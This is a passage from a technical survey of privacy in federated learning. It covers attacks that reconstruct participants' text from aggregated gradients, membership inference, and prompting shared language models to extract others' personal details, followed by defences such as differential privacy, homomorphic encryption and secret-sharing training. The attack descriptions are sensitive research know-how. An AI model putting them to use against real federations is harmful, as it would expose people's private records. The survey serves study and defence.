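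**Building candidate sentences.** To predict the next token, the model compares its hidden state, an internal summary of the text so far, with each token's row in the output table. Training moves the correct token's row towards that hidden state. If a private email contains "please call Anna", the row for "Anna" moves towards the hidden state for "please call". The attacker extends partial sentences one token at a time, keeping those where the hidden state matches the next token's row and the model assigns the wording a high probability. In a test by Shrikanth and colleagues, the attack recovered 100 sentences with both scores, 48 without the likelihood score, and none without the matching score.

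The attacker checks each candidate sentence by computing the gradient it would have produced and comparing that with $R$, token by token. If the sentence is genuine, its gradient should appear in $R$ scaled by the same factor for every token. For example, if "Anna" and "invoice" both fit with a factor of 0.008, the sentence is probably genuine, whereas factors of 0.008 and 0.03 would count against it. A common word such as "the" usually fits badly because other sentences also contribute to its gradient. The attacker accepts a candidate if at least three tokens fit, their factors agree, and one of those tokens is near the end of the sentence. The last condition rules out fragments.

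**Subtracting what it has found.** The attacker removes the gradients of the accepted sentences, each multiplied by its factor $\beta_x$, and starts again with the remainder:

$$R' = R - \sum_{x\ \text{recovered}} \beta_x \nabla L(x)$$

If two private sentences share a word and the attacker has removed one sentence's contribution to the gradient, the word's remaining gradient comes only from the other sentence, so a check that failed before can now succeed.

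Shrikanth and colleagues tested each step in a setting where four other participants each had 32 film-review sentences of 16 tokens. This gave 2,048 tokens in total, and the model had a hidden dimension of 768. The first pass recovered 51 sentences and seven more passes recovered another 49, so the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences, with no false recoveries.

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B on film reviews, medical text and emails from the energy company Enron. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. One smaller test recovered a higher share, 123 of 128 Enron sentences, with 2.7 times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. The recovered emails included names, telephone numbers and a street address. On a single GPU, recovery from the two Pythia models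 took about a minute or less for 256 tokens and 11 to 19 minutes for 1,024.

Three earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences in the same tests. They included DAGER and *SOMP* (2026), which a server can use to pick out the few candidate sentences that best explain an aggregated gradient. But this comparison puts DAGER at a disadvantage. It cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so the sentence doesn't count even if DAGER recovers all the rest. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to write their own version of SOMP.

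### Where the attack stops working

The attack works at full strength only on parallel-residual models. On GPT-2, which has a sequential design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them exact. On the larger Mistral-7B, also sequential, it recovered 7 of 32. GPT-2 uses one table for both reading and predicting tokens, as many small models for phones do, and this adds many false entries to the attacker's token list. The list included 875 of the 906 real tokens, but almost four in five of its entries were wrong.

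Larger aggregates also protect the text. Recovery fell to between 41% and 43% at 512 sentences and approached zero in the largest aggregates. Longer sentences also made the attack less accurate. The attacker recovered everything when Enron sentences were limited to 48 tokens, but one in five accepted sentences was wrong at a limit of 64 tokens, and one in three at 96.

The attack as published is a threat to small rounds, in which a few organisations each fine-tune on a few dozen sentences. It would probably recover nothing from a hospital that trains on 10,000 notes of 200 tokens in a round, because that is 2 million tokens, about 490 times the hidden dimension of GPT-J-6B.

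Shrikanth and colleagues also tested defences. Clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a certain length, had no effect, and they still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. This makes sense because clipping multiplies a participant's whole gradient by one number, and the attacker estimates the scale of each sentence anyway. When the server used FedAdam, an update rule that rescales each weight's change separately, they recovered none, though an attacker who accounts for the rescaling might do better.

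Adding Gaussian noise to the shared gradient also stopped all exact recovery at every noise level tested. The tests did not measure how much this noise would reduce model quality. The same noise might not stop later attacks, since TIGER, the successor to DAGER, still worked against noise that had stopped DAGER.

### Membership inference

Membership inference can do harm without reconstructing any training data. The attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. If a federation trains only on patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was included can reveal their diagnosis.

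Models make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, and this is the usual clue that an example was in the training data. The error from one model is weak evidence, since an easy example has a small error whether or not the model trained on it. But a participant in federated learning receives a series of models and can follow the error from round to round. According to *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), Nasr and colleagues showed that a participant can exploit this series just by observing the global models.

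*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many existing defences fail because they reduce overfitting in the finished model but leave earlier versions exposed. Bai and colleagues also found that a defence can backfire if only some participants use it. The defended participants' records become harder to distinguish from records outside the federation, but easier to distinguish from those of undefended participants.

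One proposed solution is for a group of participants to train on different classes of examples and add noise that cancels out when their updates are combined. The noise helps against a server that sees single updates, but it hides nothing in the aggregate. Protection from other participants, who receive the aggregated model, therefore has to come from using each example less often.

Secure aggregation makes it harder to attribute a record to its owner. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies in which a malicious member could learn that some company had trained on a certain sample, but not which one. This protection holds only while all the companies take part in every round. With only two companies, secure aggregation would not hide the owner, because the attacker could rule itself out.

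Some of the most alarming results assume an attacker who sees more than the aggregated model. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report attacks with nearly 100% accuracy in most tests on four language models. Their attacker is a server that sees each participant's gradient separately, which secure aggregation would prevent. The result is therefore weak evidence of what participants can infer from the global model.

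### Prompting the shared model

Participants can also try to extract somebody else's data by prompting a shared language model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, simulated five organisations that fine-tuned models on Chinese legal documents. The attacker prompted the model with the words that came before names, addresses and birthdays in its own documents. It tried to extract 8,870 personal details that appeared in another participant's data but not in its own.

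With about a million queries, the attacker obtained 22.9% of the personal details from the Qwen1-8B model. With 45 million queries, it obtained 56.6%, or roughly one new detail for every 9,000 queries. Masking the details before training reduced the 22.9% only to 22.7%.

Most of these details probably did not leak from the federation. Hu and colleagues also attacked the original models, before federated training, and extracted almost as many. In that comparison, the fine-tuned Qwen model produced 2,483 of the details and the original produced 2,319. For Baichuan2-7B, the figures were 2,568 and 2,566. The legal documents were public, so they may have been in both models' pretraining data.

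Hu and colleagues also tested two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents. After one round of federated training, the attacker scored 23% and 26%. This is better evidence of leakage, but the score counts every exact match, including common names or dates that the model produces by chance among a million answers.

*Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower rates. The team prompted a model with the openings of one participant's texts and used a plagiarism detector to look for another participant's text in the output. In their main tests, between 0% and 1.4% of prompts produced a match. Hu and colleagues give a share of the victim's details rather than a share of prompts, so both sets of figures can be right. Even a 1% success rate would matter if the attacker can send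 a million prompts.

Training small adapters instead of the whole model can reduce memorisation by a factor of up to ten, according to *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, 2025). This reduction is an average and isn't guaranteed for any particular patient.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee, and it applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. The inequality that defines it, introduced earlier, holds for every set of outcomes. Take the set of models that would lead an attacker to answer "yes, this person's data was used". The definition then becomes

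$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{used}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not used}) + \delta$$

The attacker can therefore make more correct accusations only by also making more false ones. If both cases are equally likely beforehand and $\delta$ is negligible, the attacker is right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. This limit is 52% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and over 99% for $\varepsilon = 5$, although real attackers usually do worse.

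Deng and colleagues report that their attack remains effective under strong differential privacy defences. Success well above the limit implied by the stated $\varepsilon$ would mean that the noise did not provide that $\varepsilon$ for the data the attacker saw.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, showed how to build the guarantee into federated averaging. A round has four steps:

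1. The server selects each participant independently, with a fixed probability.
2. Each selected participant trains as usual and clips its update $\Delta$ to a maximum length $S$, replacing it with $\Delta \cdot \min(1, S/\lVert\Delta\rVert)$.
3. The server adds up the updates and divides by the expected number of participants, $n$.
4. It adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the average, with standard deviation $\sigma = zS/n$. The number $z$ is the noise multiplier.

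Suppose the clipping length is 1, a round has 1,000 participants and the noise multiplier is 1. An update of (3, 4) has length 5, so the participant shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). One participant can therefore move the average by at most 1/1,000, whatever their data contains. The noise added to each coordinate has a standard deviation of $1 \times 1/1{,}000 = 0.001$, which equals the most that one participant can move the average.

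In a model with a million weights, noise of 0.001 per weight produces a noise vector with a length of about $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$, the maximum possible length of the average update. Training can still succeed because the noise points in a new random direction each round, while the useful parts of the updates accumulate. The noise does more harm to larger models, as NIST warns, and also to small federations. With four hospitals instead of 1,000 phones, the noise would be 0.25 per weight, or 250 times as much.

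**The privacy budget.** Every round releases another model, so $\varepsilon$ grows during training. McMahan and colleagues calculated it for a population of a million users, with $\delta$ at about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$:

| Expected participants per round | Noise multiplier | $\varepsilon$ after 1 round | After 1,000 rounds | After 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 2.44 |
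| 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 32.38 |

Adding up the privacy loss from each of the 1,000 rounds in the first row would give 1,170. The bound is only 1.28 because each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking part in any given round, and because the calculation tracks the combined effect of the noise more precisely. This bound relies on random selection, which is hard to achieve with phones that are available only while idle and charging. Hospitals that take part in every round get no benefit from random selection.

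In tests with 763,430 users, the differentially private model matched the 17.5% word-prediction accuracy of ordinary training, with $\varepsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$. McMahan and colleagues achieved this by using about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, which increased computation about 60-fold. With more noise and fewer users per round, $\varepsilon$ fell to 2.0 and accuracy to 16.3%.

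Starting from a model trained on public data and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning reduces the loss of accuracy. NIST cites language models trained this way that were nearly as accurate as models trained without differential privacy. This approach does not protect the public data.

### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, the participants have to trust it not to skip this step or keep a copy of the average without noise.

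Participants can instead each add enough noise to protect their own update, which is called local differential privacy. In the example, each of the 1,000 participants might add noise of 1 to every coordinate. The sum of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributions, so the average contains noise of about 0.032 instead of 0.001. Capano and colleagues cite a Google telemetry system of this kind that failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

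A third option combines small amounts of noise with secure aggregation. Each participant adds noise of only 0.032, which brings the noise in the total to 1 and the noise in the average to 0.001, as before. The server sees only the noisy total. Because secure aggregation uses whole numbers that wrap around, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) developed a version with whole-number noise in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. It essentially matched the accuracy of server-side noise with less than 16 bits per value.

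This option depends on the participants, who may leave out their noise, drop out of the round, or collude with the attacker and reveal their noise. If half of the noise is missing or known to the attacker, the rest amounts to about 0.0007 instead of 0.001.

Noise added by participants can fail to protect against a malicious server, although NIST describes it as doing so. A server that surrounds one real phone with simulated ones would see that phone's update with noise of only 0.032, far too little to hide an update of length 1. *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) generates the noise in a joint computation involving several servers, and proves security even if most participants collude with one of the servers. Its accuracy was 90% on MNIST, a handwritten-digit task on which ordinary networks exceed 99%.

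### What the guarantee leaves unprotected

A differential privacy guarantee applies only to the unit it is defined for. If that unit is one record, a patient with twenty scans gets much weaker protection than the stated $\varepsilon$. McMahan and colleagues protected each user's whole history because someone might type the same password several times. Even user-level protection does not fully hide a secret that several people share, such as a family's address.

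Facts about groups can also leak. A model that protects every patient may still reveal that one hospital treats unusually many drug overdoses, because no single patient's data determines this. Hiding that fact would require a guarantee for the whole hospital, with the 250-fold noise of the four-hospital example. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* also covers work by Melis and colleagues, who inferred properties of participants' data unrelated to the model's task.

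Noise does not protect the weights as property either. Once a model satisfies differential privacy, anyone can copy, publish or query it without weakening the guarantee for the people in the training data. But that guarantee does not help a company that paid for the model, because a participant or server operator who copies the noisy weights has a working model. The less the noise has reduced its accuracy, the more the copy is worth.

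## Hiding the global model from the server

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but reveals their sum, and therefore the global model. A stricter goal is for the server to combine the updates without learning anything about them, their sum or the resulting model, apart from facts such as the model's size and who took part.

Hiding the global model from the server matters when the server's operator has no claim to the model. Hospitals might hire a cloud company only for aggregation, or rival banks might train a fraud-detection model that they plan to sell. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) gives commercial federations as a case where participants may not want an untrusted server to see the model.

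In a federation of hospitals, the server does not need to see the global model, because it only does the arithmetic. The hospitals need the aggregate to start the next round. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) traces the practice of showing the server the sum to wireless sensor networks, where a collector needs the total and the sensors never see it.

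### Adding encrypted weights

Federated averaging needs little more than addition, which homomorphic encryption handles well. In the simplest version, a round works like this:

1. The participants share one secret key, created before training, and a matching public key for encrypting.
2. Each participant turns its weights into whole numbers, packs many of them into each ciphertext (encrypted message) and sends the ciphertexts to the server.
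3. The server adds the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted sum.
4. The participants decrypt the sum and divide it by the total number of examples.

A miniature version uses the secret key 37 and calculates modulo 10,000, which means keeping only the last four digits of each result. To encrypt a value $m$, a hospital picks a random number $a$ and a small error $e$, and sends $a$ and $b = 37a + 100m + e$.

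| Hospital | Value $m$ | Random $a$ | Error $e$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,234 | 2 | 6,160 |
| 2 | 7 | 4,071 | −1 | 1,326 |
| 3 | 9 | 8,352 | 3 | 9,927 |

The server adds the $a$ column to get 3,657 and the $b$ column to get 7,413. The hospitals subtract 37 × 3,657 from 7,413, which leaves 2,104. Rounding to the nearest hundred removes the errors, and dividing the resulting 2,100 by 100 gives 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9.

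Without the errors, anyone who guessed one hospital's value could solve for the key, 37. Real schemes also replace each number with a polynomial that has thousands of coefficients, which makes the key infeasible to find and lets one ciphertext carry thousands of weights. Of the two dominant schemes, BFV rounds the errors away and returns exact whole numbers, while CKKS leaves them in and would return something like 21.04, which is usually accurate enough for a neural network.

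Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning: An approach with Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, show how whole-number arithmetic can limit the size of a training round. They clip each weight to a fixed range and scale it to an integer from −127 to 127. If the range is −2 to 2, a weight of 0.8 becomes 51 and converts back to 0.803. The server multiplies each update by the participant's amount of data before adding, and the total has to fit below a modulus of 65,537. That left room for only four participants per round with 63 batches of data each. BFV also can't divide, so the participants do the division themselves.

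### What the encryption costs

Packing many numbers into each ciphertext greatly reduces traffic. In *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026), a single 8-byte number is encrypted into a 109 KB ciphertext, or 446 KB with larger security parameters. The smaller ciphertext has 4,096 coefficients. If each carried an 8-byte number, the ciphertext would be about 3.4 times the size of the plaintext instead of 13,600 times.

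Poor packing may also explain the figures in *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026). None of the unencrypted models exceeded 0.02 MiB, but one model's parameters reached 518.65 MiB with encryption. If each weight was originally 4 bytes, it took up about 100 KB once encrypted, roughly the size of a whole ciphertext. Encryption typically added 20 to 30 minutes to training, mainly because the server took longer to aggregate.

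*FedHENet* (2026) is one of the lower-overhead methods and needs only one round of training. With ten participants on an image task, encryption increased the size of each upload 2.25-fold and computing time by less than 5%. *Efficient Federated Learning with Low-Rank Updates under Homomorphic Encryption* (Ahmed, Alsharkawy and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of values to encrypt by representing a large matrix of changes as the product of two thin matrices.

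Adding the ciphertexts often takes less time than encrypting or decrypting them. With BFV and a model of about 8,000 weights, Correia and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for a participant to encrypt, 2.9 seconds to decrypt and 0.09 seconds for the server to combine four updates. Local training took 10.7 seconds. But from the third round on, the BFV system ran out of memory on a machine with 51 GB, and participants dropped out as a result.

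*Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) reported that encryption overhead can reach 1,200%. The figure comes from *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis. Yüksel divided 21,799 heart recordings among simulated hospitals in four ways and encrypted the exchanges with CKKS.

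| How the hospitals divide the data | Accuracy | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients, same measurements | 97.8% | 30% |
| Same patients, different measurements | 99.9% | 456% |
| A mixture of both | 98.2% | 58% |
| A mixture in which one hospital also runs the server and holds the diagnoses | 97.1% | 1,200% |

Only the first row matches the hospitals in the example, which each train the model on their own patients and then average the results. When hospitals hold different measurements of the same patients, they also have to exchange encrypted intermediate results during training. In the 1,200% case, the server is one of the hospitals, so that figure isn't the overhead of hiding a model from an outside company. The abstract of the earlier journal article, *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026), gives a range of 30% to 456%.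 For ordinary federated averaging, 30% is the relevant figure from this work, though a larger model or a real network could change it.

### Who holds the key

In the miniature example, all three hospitals know the key 37. If hospital 3 gives it to the server, the server can decrypt hospital 1's message and read the value 5. One colluding participant therefore exposes every update in every round, along with the model. Hospital 3 can also decrypt the other hospitals' messages itself if it intercepts them, so each hospital also needs a private connection to the server. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that one malicious participant could break the confidentiality of their system. The outside authority that issues the system's keys could also break it.

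Threshold encryption, also known as multiparty encryption, splits the key so that nobody holds all of it. The hospitals could pick the shares 12, 20 and 5, which add up to 37, and create the public key together without revealing them. To decrypt the sum, each hospital multiplies 3,657 by its own share. The results end in 3,884, 3,140 and 8,285, and their sum ends in 5,309. Subtracting this from 7,413 gives 2,104, as before.

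The server now needs all three hospitals to decrypt one hospital's update, so one absent hospital can block the round. A federation of ten could instead let any seven members decrypt, which tolerates three absences but allows seven colluding members to expose an update.

The hospitals must also keep their partial results from the server, or it can finish the decryption itself. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* that xMK-CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme that gives each participant a share of the key, protects individual updates but leaves the global model visible to the server.

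Each hospital has to add noise to its partial result during decryption, because without noise the result reveals the hospital's key share. For example, anyone who knows 3,657 and 3,884 can solve for the share, 12.

The final result can also reveal the key. Suppose the hospitals send the unrounded 2,104 back to the server, perhaps because it is supposed to receive the finished model. The server subtracts it from 7,413 to get 5,309, and the only key that turns 3,657 into 5,309 is 37. CKKS is exposed to this attack because its results contain the errors. BFV normally rounds them away, but attackers have recovered keys by exploiting its occasional decryption failures.

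The usual remedy is to add enough noise during decryption to hide the original errors. According to Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, this can easily double the traffic, because every encrypted number needs enough digits to hold the noise. In their protocol, each participant encrypts under its own key, and the participants cancel the original errors during decryption, so a normal amount of noise is enough. They prove the protocol secure against a server that colludes with all but one of the participants, provided everyone is semi-honest.

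*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) shows that CKKS can still produce more compact ciphertexts than BFV under this heavy noise, contrary to earlier findings.

The semi-honest assumption matters because a malicious server could return hospital 1's ciphertext in place of the encrypted sum. If the hospitals decrypted it and reported the result to the server, the server would learn hospital 1's update.

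Splitting the key also does not stop a participant from leaking the model, because every hospital is supposed to learn the sum, 21, and any of them can send it to the server.

### Shifting the work to the server

Hybrid homomorphic encryption keeps uploads small by letting participants encrypt with a fast conventional cipher. For example, a hospital hides the value 5 by adding 30 and sends 35, together with a homomorphic encryption of 30. The server subtracts the encrypted 30 from 35, which leaves an encrypted 5 that it can add to the other hospitals' values.

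The hospital encrypts only a short key, and the server uses that encrypted key to compute all the numbers that hide the weights, without seeing those numbers. The method would save nothing if the hospital had to encrypt a separate number for every weight. Correia and colleagues used BFV together with PASTA, a cipher designed to make the server's computation less demanding.

Uploads shrank more than 2,000-fold compared with BFV alone. Downloads stayed the same because the server still returns BFV ciphertexts, so total traffic fell by only half. Each round took a participant 12.5 seconds instead of 17.9, with both times including the unencrypted training. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.6%, compared with 98.9% without encryption.

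The server needed 1,451 seconds to convert one participant's 8,000 weights, or 1.6 hours per round for four participants. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with a million weights would take about 50 hours per participant on the same machine. A faster server working in parallel would help, but this prototype is far from practical for a language model. *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (Nguyen, Khan and colleagues, 2025) also proposes hybrid encryption for federated learning.

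### Encrypting only some of the weights

Participants can also reduce the work of encryption by encrypting only the most revealing parts of each update. In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of choosing these parts against the gradient inversion attacks Inverting Gradients, which targets images, and LAMP and DAGER, which target text. They looked for the smallest encrypted share of the update that made reconstructions poor, which for text meant a word-overlap score of 0.2 or less.

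| Attack and model | Largest gradient entries | Entries most sensitive to the input | Entries for the largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, two image models | 20% | 30% | Failed |
| LAMP, BERT | 40% | Failed | Failed |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | 10% | 60% or failed | Failed |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 1% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.2% |

Encrypting the largest gradient entries worked best overall and required no extra calculation, whereas even an approximate sensitivity calculation took about 45 minutes on GPT-2. Encrypting only the attention layers, 23% of the gradient, did not stop the LAMP attack, which still achieved a word-overlap score of 0.71.

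Gu and colleagues justify the choice of large entries with a bound on how close a reconstruction $x^*$ can come to the private data $x_0$:

$$\lVert x^* - x_0 \rVert \ge \frac{1}{C}\,\lVert g^* - g_0 \rVert$$

Here $g^*$ and $g_0$ are the gradients that the two produce, and $C$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the data. If the attacker can only guess the hidden entries at random, hiding large entries keeps the gradients far apart, so the reconstruction stays inaccurate.

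But an attacker may not need to guess, because gradients repeat a lot of information. The earlier patient record (3, 5) produced the gradient entries 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. A second output with an error signal of 0.01 would add 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01. Encrypting the three largest entries hides half of the gradient, but an attacker can still divide 0.03 and 0.05 by 0.01 to get 3 and 5. The bound doesn't exclude this, since an attacker who recovers the exact record can also calculate the hidden entries.

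The experiments therefore provide fairly weak evidence, and only about three attacks. They used ten images for Inverting Gradients, ten sentences per dataset for DAGER and five for LAMP. Each gradient came from a single example, which is a hard case for the defence. On the other hand, LAMP did not use the embedding layer's gradient, which can reveal which words occurred in the text.

Selective encryption also fails to hide the model. If the participants encrypt 10% of each update, the server can read the other 90% and track those weights throughout training. A consortium that wants to hide its model from the server has to encrypt every update in full.

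### Masks that only the participants remove

EIFL, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, hides the model without homomorphic encryption. It uses the pairwise masks and self-masks of the 2017 secure aggregation protocol, but the participants remove them instead of the server. In the earlier example, the values 5, 7 and 9 became the masked messages 67, 53 and 20. With arithmetic modulo 100, EIFL continues from there as follows:

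1. Before sending their masked models, the participants exchange encrypted shares of their masking keys and self-mask seeds, as in the 2017 protocol. Each also gives the others a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts.
2. The server adds the masked models and returns the total, 140, which becomes 40. The pairwise masks have cancelled, but the self-masks remain.
3. The participants exchange short values for checking the server's addition.
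4. Each participant encrypts its self-mask seed, and the shares it holds for others, with its symmetric key. The server forwards these messages without being able to read them.
5. The participants regenerate the self-masks 20, 35 and 64 and subtract their total, 119, from 40. The result is −79, which becomes 21.

EIFL needs only fast conventional encryption to hide the seeds and shares from the server. If a participant drops out during step 3, the server sends that participant's masked model to the others so they can subtract it from the total.

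Liao and colleagues report that, with 100 participants and 100,000 weights, EIFL's additional encryption and decryption take about 4 milliseconds per participant, compared with 31 seconds for an earlier scheme, VCD-FL. This comparison is favorable to EIFL because it excludes the time for removing the masks. That took each participant about 4.3 seconds, and in ordinary secure aggregation the server would do it. Even with that time included, EIFL's total is much lower than VCD-FL's encryption time. Each participant transferred a little under 1 MB.

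Rounding the weights to 16 bits reduced accuracy by 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points in two image tests. In a third, with handwriting from different people, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.4%.

The secrecy proof covers only what the server sees. It allows for a malicious server but assumes that the participants are semi-honest and do not collude with it. Every participant holds all the symmetric keys, so a single participant could give them to the server, which could then remove the self-masks and read the model. The pairwise masks would still hide individual updates, so this leak would do less damage than a leaked key in shared-key homomorphic encryption.

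### Training a model the server cannot inspect

A server that can't read the model can't test it either. Yıldırım and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to judge whether training is still making progress, when to stop, and whether a participant is damaging the model, deliberately or through poor data. Some robust aggregation rules can run on encrypted updates, but they require more complex calculations than a sum.

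Participants who can decrypt the model can do the testing. In Correia and colleagues' system, they measure its accuracy on their own data and report the scores to the server, which averages them. The server then depends on honest reports, and it learns from the scores how good the model is.

Yıldırım and colleagues propose a way to inspect the model in a stricter system, where participants train on encrypted weights and neither they nor the server can read the model. In selected rounds, the server adds noise to a copy of the encrypted model, and the participants jointly decrypt that copy to inspect it. Training continues from the original, so the noise doesn't accumulate.

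On a handwriting task, adding noise only to the final model gave a test loss, a measure of error, of 1.09, compared with 2.37 for adding it to every update. The estimated $\varepsilon$ was also lower, at 4.32 instead of 7.26, but these estimates come from simulated attacks and are not mathematical guarantees. Each inspection reveals more about the training data. The main analysis also assumes that the server doesn't collude with participants, because the server knows the noise it added and could help them remove it.

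In EIFL and ordinary homomorphic aggregation, participants receive a readable copy of the model every round, so they can inspect it without such measures. A bank that leaves the fraud consortium can therefore keep its copy.

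## Hiding the global model from the participants who train it

A bank that leaves an ordinary federation can keep the model for three reasons:

1. The bank trains on its own computers, which need readable weights to do so.
2. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them.
3. The bank receives the whole model, not just part of it.

A defence has to change at least one of these facts. Secret sharing lets several parties train a model together without any of them being able to read its weights. Protected hardware runs the training on the bank's premises but prevents the bank's staff from reading the weights. Splitting the model by layers gives each participant only some of the layers.

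Hiding the weights would also help protect the training data. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which recovered other participants' sentences from successive global models, works only if the attacker can read those models.

### Training on secret shares

Suppose two servers hold a weight, 7, as the shares 62 and 45, again keeping only the last two digits of every result. They hold a value from a patient's record, 5, as the shares 38 and 67. To add the two numbers, each server adds its own two shares. The results, 0 and 12, are shares of the sum.

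Multiplication takes more work. The servers need two random numbers, say 4 and 9, and their product, 36, all of which they also hold only as shares. They then reveal two differences to each other, 7 − 4 = 3 and 5 − 9 = −4. For a weight $w$, a data value $x$ and random numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$wx = (w-a)(x-b) + (w-a)\,b + (x-b)\,a + ab$$

In the example, this gives −12 + 27 − 16 + 36 = 35. Each server can compute its share of the total because it knows both differences and holds shares of $a$, $b$ and $ab$. The differences reveal nothing as long as the servers use each pair of random numbers only once. Neural networks also need comparisons, for example to replace negative values with zero, and these require the servers to exchange more messages.

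*WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of computation to hide the model from both participants and servers. Each participant splits its training data into shares and sends one to each server in a local cluster. The cluster trains the model on the shares. A group of global servers, which also hold only shares, then averages the models from all the clusters. Participants never receive any weights and can go offline once they have sent their data.

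The data therefore leaves the participants' devices, which federated learning was supposed to avoid. Marx and colleagues argue that people will accept this if the servers belong to organisations they trust not to conspire, such as the police, a court and a private company in their country.

The method is slow even for a small digit-recognition network. One round with ten participants took a cluster 315 seconds and generated 5.28 GB of traffic between its servers. The same training took 0.07 seconds without protection, so secret sharing made it about 4,500 times slower. Averaging the models from ten clusters took 0.023 seconds because it doesn't multiply secret values.

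With ten clusters working in parallel, 500 rounds take about 44 hours, compared with 438 hours for a single cluster. The participants have little to do, and each uploads about 3.3 MB on average over the whole period. Accuracy was 98.95%, slightly above the 98.72% of ordinary federated averaging. Marx and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the pooled data of ten participants at a time.

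Their prototype assumes semi-honest servers and a trusted helper that supplies the random numbers. If the helper told one server that $a$ was 4, that server could add the revealed difference, 3, and learn that the weight is 7. Every cluster also receives a full set of shares of the global model, so the servers in any one cluster can reconstruct it if they all collude. Adding clusters speeds up training but also creates more groups of servers that could leak the model.

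Participants can train without outside servers by keeping the weights homomorphically encrypted, but this can take a lot of storage. Marx and colleagues cite 314 GB per participant for Poseidon, a system that trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits, and 4.9 GB for its successor, Hercules. Both systems also approximate the network's nonlinear steps, which reduces accuracy.

### Training in pairs, or with the model's owner

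Ghinani and Sadredini (2025) argue in *FuSeFL* that hospitals and banks, which have their own computers, should not have to send data to outside servers, even in shares. In their design, two aggregation servers hold the model as shares and send them to pairs of participants. For a weight of 7, one participant might receive 62 and its partner 45, which add to 7 modulo 100, so neither learns the weight. The partners exchange shares of their data, train the model together and return shares of the result to the servers.

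Two partners who collude can add their numbers, 62 and 45, and read the model. To prevent this, one of the two servers, which everyone has to trust, pairs the participants anonymously, relays their messages and changes the pairs every round. Anonymity might work among thousands of phones, but a hospital in a federation of four could find its partner by calling the other three.

A participant who holds 62 could also collude with the server that holds 45. Ghinani and Sadredini assume this does not happen, and they consider collusion between participants from different pairs harmless. Such collusion is harmless only if the servers refresh the shares for each pair, for instance by changing 62 and 45 to 80 and 27. If every pair received the same shares, a participant with 62 could add it to the 45 held by someone in another pair.

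With 16,000 participants, FuSeFL trained up to 9.5 times faster than WW-FL with 16 clusters, because all the pairs work at the same time. But its communication took about 32 times as long as WW-FL's. All the software ran on one four-core machine, so the experiments do not show what this trade-off would be over real connections.

When one company owns the model, it can keep the weights and give the participants no shares of them. In *Pencil* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the company trains with one data provider at a time. The two compute each layer jointly, using homomorphic encryption and secret sharing, so the provider never sees the weights and the company never sees the data. The company can switch to another provider at any step without extra overhead. *Pencil* uses no outside servers that could pool their shares, and it claims security even if any of the parties collude, provided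 that they all follow the protocol.

Training a simple digit-recognition network took less than five hours, and adapting ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, to a new task took less than eight. These times are far more practical than WW-FL's, although the experiments are not directly comparable.

Pencil hides the model from the providers but reveals their updates to the company. The company knows the weights before and after every step, so it can subtract them to get the update from a single provider's batch and could then attempt gradient inversion. Providers can add noise to their updates for differential privacy, but this is optional.

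### Protected hardware and shuffled weights

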